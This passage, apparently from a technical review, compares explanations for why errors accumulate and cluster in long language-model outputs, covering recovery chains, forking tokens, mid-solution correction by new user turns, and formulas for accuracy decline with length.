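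The chain does worse at explaining the effect of position. In the chain, a planted error raises the chance that the text is contaminated d steps later by 0.95^d, which is 60 percentage points after 10 steps and 8 after 50. Late errors should therefore be more likely than early ones to spoil the final answer, but in Jia and Mu's experiment, early errors spoiled it about twice as often.

In an appendix to their study of failed agents, Wang and colleagues add irreversible failure as a third state, alongside clean and contaminated. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability r. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. Every run still fails eventually, but the average time to failure, calculated from the same probabilities,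 rises from 53 steps to 220. Wang and colleagues chose the probabilities for illustration and did not fit them to data.

There is also evidence that errors become more likely after an error. A coding agent running GPT-4 eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. In another study, which held the model and task fixed, a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls raised the chance of another departure at the next call by 22.7 percentage points. Both results are consistent with either the recovery chain or a branching process.

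Wang and colleagues point out that task difficulty may explain part of the first result. They cite a study of programs that predict which agent runs will fail. Nearly all of the programs' apparent success came from comparing runs on different tasks. Early in a run, the programs could barely distinguish failures from successes on the same task.

### Points of no return

If the recovery rate is zero, a text that has gone wrong stays wrong. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that decide the outcome in this way. They took answers that GPT-3.5 had given to questions from seven sets of tasks. At each token, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per answer.

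One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the answer, the most likely outcome was the correct name, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", and nearly every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara, another actress. When the experimenters replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the likely answers changed completely. Some forks were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis.

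A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in the likely outcome in 63% of answers on one word puzzle, 43% on MMLU, 27% on GSM8K and none on a coin-flipping task. To include forks that the model could have taken but did not, let h_t be the total probability of the alternatives at token t that would greatly change the likely outcome. The chance of getting through t tokens without sampling one of them is

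S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t)

The paper prints a different formula for S, 1 minus the product of the hazards, but that value would rise as the text got longer, whereas the paper's curves fall. By the end of the text, S averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. A model generating the same answer again would therefore have had, on average, at least a 67% chance of sampling a token that changed where the answer was heading.

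However, a fork is not necessarily an error. In one physics question, the likely outcome settled when the model wrote the first digit of its answer, which it had given a probability of 54%. If an answer is uncertain until the text states it, the text has a fork at that point. On three of the tasks, many of the abrupt changes came near the end. A fork that is an error could also be the root of a branching process whose offspring follow so reliably that the outcome is settled at once.

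Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut newer models' failed solutions to competition problems at ten evenly spaced points and had the model Qwen3-4B continue 16 times from each. In the solutions they show, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low.

The success rate must reach zero by the end of any failed solution, whatever the mechanism, so only the sharpness of the drop is informative. In a solution of 8,000 tokens, the cuts are about 800 tokens apart. If errors and their offspring are 10 tokens apart, a branching process could go through dozens of generations between two cuts, and the drop would still look sudden.

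The token limit is another possible cause. The original text and its continuation together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, so cutting the text late left little room for a new attempt. Qwen3-4B's solutions to one set of problems averaged about 7,700 tokens, which suggests that many hit the limit before reaching an answer.

### The same words in a new turn

Jeon and colleagues also tried to redirect the model after a cut by inserting words such as "Wait" or "Solve with a different way" into the model's own text and having it continue. The success rate stayed close to the rate without them, and an irrelevant word such as "turtle" did about as well. The model succeeded much more often when the same instructions appeared in a new user message, and even an empty user message helped.

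Jeon and colleagues built a correction method, UPTURN, on this result. One small neural network flags solutions that are probably wrong, and another chooses where to cut them. UPTURN then adds a user message with the words "Resolve this concisely" and has the model continue. Across four models and six sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Inserting the words into the model's own text gave smaller gains, even when they trained a separate network to choose the best place to insert them.

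A solution that looked beyond recovery could therefore still succeed after the conversation's format changed. Similarly, inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn had brought back refusals in the middle of harmful answers. This fits a recovery chain in which r is close to zero within a turn and much larger at the start of a new one. In a branching process, the errors would stay in the context and could keep causing new ones, so a new turn would have to weaken the effect of all of them at once.

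Part of the benefit probably comes from saving tokens. When UPTURN cuts a solution inside the model's reasoning, it closes the reasoning before adding the message. For the DeepSeek model, it also inserts an empty reasoning section in the new reply, so the model answers without further reasoning. These changes help a model finish within the token limit. The instruction to be concise also worked better than any other wording. With three times as many tokens, sampling 32 solutions was as accurate as UPTURN for both Qwen3 models, although the DeepSeek model still gained 7 points from UPTURN.

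### Fewer choices as the text grows

A point of no return could also develop gradually, as the model has fewer and fewer plausible ways to continue. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with their branching factor (unrelated to R):

B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and N is its length in tokens. If the model always chose among four equally likely tokens, B would be 4.

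B usually fell as the text got longer. Training that turns a base model into a chat model lowered B by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply B could fall from 12 to 1.2. A value of 1.2 corresponds to choosing the most likely token about 95% of the time and a single alternative otherwise. Yang and colleagues replaced the model's own beginnings with other ones and found that the decline over a text is largely independent of the task and comes from the model conditioning on its own output. Unexpected material in the context temporarily raised B again.

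The remaining choices are unevenly distributed. Jeon and colleagues measured the entropy of the next token in failed solutions. For Qwen3-4B, the median was 0.61 just after a paragraph break, equivalent to about 1.8 plausible tokens, and 0.008 elsewhere, equivalent to barely more than one. A model that has gone wrong may therefore have few opportunities to change course. These opportunities also occur away from paragraph breaks, since only 18% of Qwen3-4B's most uncertain positions were within two tokens of a break.

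Narrowing would make both wrong and correct courses harder to leave. If it lowered a and r in the recovery chain by the same proportion, the share of contaminated steps would stay at 20%, but both contaminated and clean stretches would get longer. Yang and colleagues measured how predictable the text was, not whether it was correct, so their results do not show that narrowing makes errors more common.

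### One cause for many errors

Hard passages are not the only shared cause that could make errors cluster. For repetitive tasks, Raju and Netrapalli propose the build-up of inaccuracies in attention. They represent the accumulated inaccuracy as q independent random components, each with a typical size that grows in proportion to the length c of the task. The output is wrong if the combined size exceeds a threshold. With a noise parameter r (not the recovery rate), the accuracy is

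P(correct) = P(χ²_q < q/(rc²))

where χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q standard normal variables. For q = 2, this simplifies to

P(correct) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 79% at length 50 and 40% at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding numbers and listing the moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The formula described the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well in almost every case, but it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did fit when the prompt specified a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, so the model may normally switch methods depending on the length of the numbers.

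They also tested the proposed cause by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the numbers in a multiplication task as polynomials. This labels each digit with its place, which should make the relevant digits easier to select. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This is better evidence for that cause than a good fit, though the new prompt also changed the method of calculation.

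Like other measures of flawless outputs, the formula does not describe what happens after a first error. Its assumption about how noise grows is also uncertain. If errors in attention were independent across the context, their typical size would grow with the square root of length, and Raju and Netrapalli found that a version of the formula with this assumption fits about as well.

Hou and colleagues explain the sudden loss of accuracy that they observed on similar tasks with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each position is either right or wrong, the prompt pushes every position toward being right, and random couplings link all pairs of positions. Some couplings make two positions likely to go wrong together, and others do the opposite. When the couplings are weak, the chance of a perfect output of length N is approximately

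P(correct) = exp(−aN − bN²)

where a comes from errors at single positions and b from the couplings. For example, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.0001, accuracy is 74% at length 50, 33% at length 100 and 1.5% at length 200.

The sudden loss comes from Hou and colleagues' assumption that the strength of each coupling stays fixed as the text grows, which lets the number of pairs eventually overwhelm the effect of the prompt. The same model has no sudden loss under the scaling that physicists normally use. The model's couplings also run in both directions, although in autoregressive generation a later token can't affect an earlier one. Hou and colleagues describe the mechanism as an open question, and four different two-parameter formulas fitted their data about equally well.

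Their method provides more direct evidence that errors cluster. They put ten separate problems in each prompt and found that results within a reply were correlated. On the hardest task, multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, the number of correct answers per reply had about five times the variance expected from independent problems, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two answers in the same reply. The problems had no logical connection, so either mistakes in one answer led to mistakes in the next, or something affected the whole reply. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by planting an error in the first answer and checking the other nine.

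The task can also be a shared cause. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* describes each task by how strongly the tokens of a correct output depend on one another. Under its assumptions, it proves an upper bound on accumulated error when these dependencies are short-range and a lower bound when they are long-range. The same model could therefore accumulate errors quickly in an essay and slowly in a program.

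In the running-sum experiment, planting invented errors reduced accuracy at a fixed length for most of the models tested. Shared causes alone cannot explain this drop, because planted errors would then have no effect. The drop did not appear in the Qwen3 models that reason before answering, so a shared cause remains a sufficient explanation for them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can use error counts from texts of different lengths to help separate contagion from a shared cause. In the earlier Hawkes example, with R at 0.8 and an error rate of 0.5%, the variance of the error count is about 25 times what independent errors would give, and this ratio levels off in long texts. Suppose instead that errors are independent within each text, but half of all texts have an error rate of 0.1% and the other half 0.9%, so the average is still 0.5%. The ratio is then about 4 for texts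 of 1,000 tokens and 33 for texts of 10,000, and it keeps growing with length.

Planting and correcting errors tests the explanations more directly. The table shows what each explanation predicts alone, though real text may combine several. A correction here changes only the error and leaves the later text in place. Correcting roots made the trees of Jiang and colleagues much smaller, which counts against shared causes as the only explanation but fits several of the others.

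| Explanation | Several planted errors | Position of a planted error | Correcting a root or its descendants | Error counts across texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | Each starts its own line, so all k lines die out with probability q^k | Early errors have more text in which to cause others | Correcting the root prevents its future offspring, but its descendants' lines continue | Wide variation; the variance ratio levels off if R is below 1 |
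| Key tokens | Only errors at key positions matter | Depends on the kind of token, not its distance from the end | Correcting a wrong key token helps; correcting other errors does not | Few serious errors, which vary about as much as independent ones |
| Recovery chain | A second error adds nothing while the text is contaminated | Late errors are more likely to spoil the final answer | A correction that restores the clean state ends all errors at once | Wide variation; the variance ratio levels off |
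| Point of no return | One error at the fork is enough | Decisive at the fork, irrelevant after it | Neither helps after the fork; the model must restart from before it | Two groups of texts, nearly clean and mostly wrong |
| Shared causes | No effect on later errors | No effect on later errors | No effect on later errors | The variance ratio keeps growing if the cause differs between texts |
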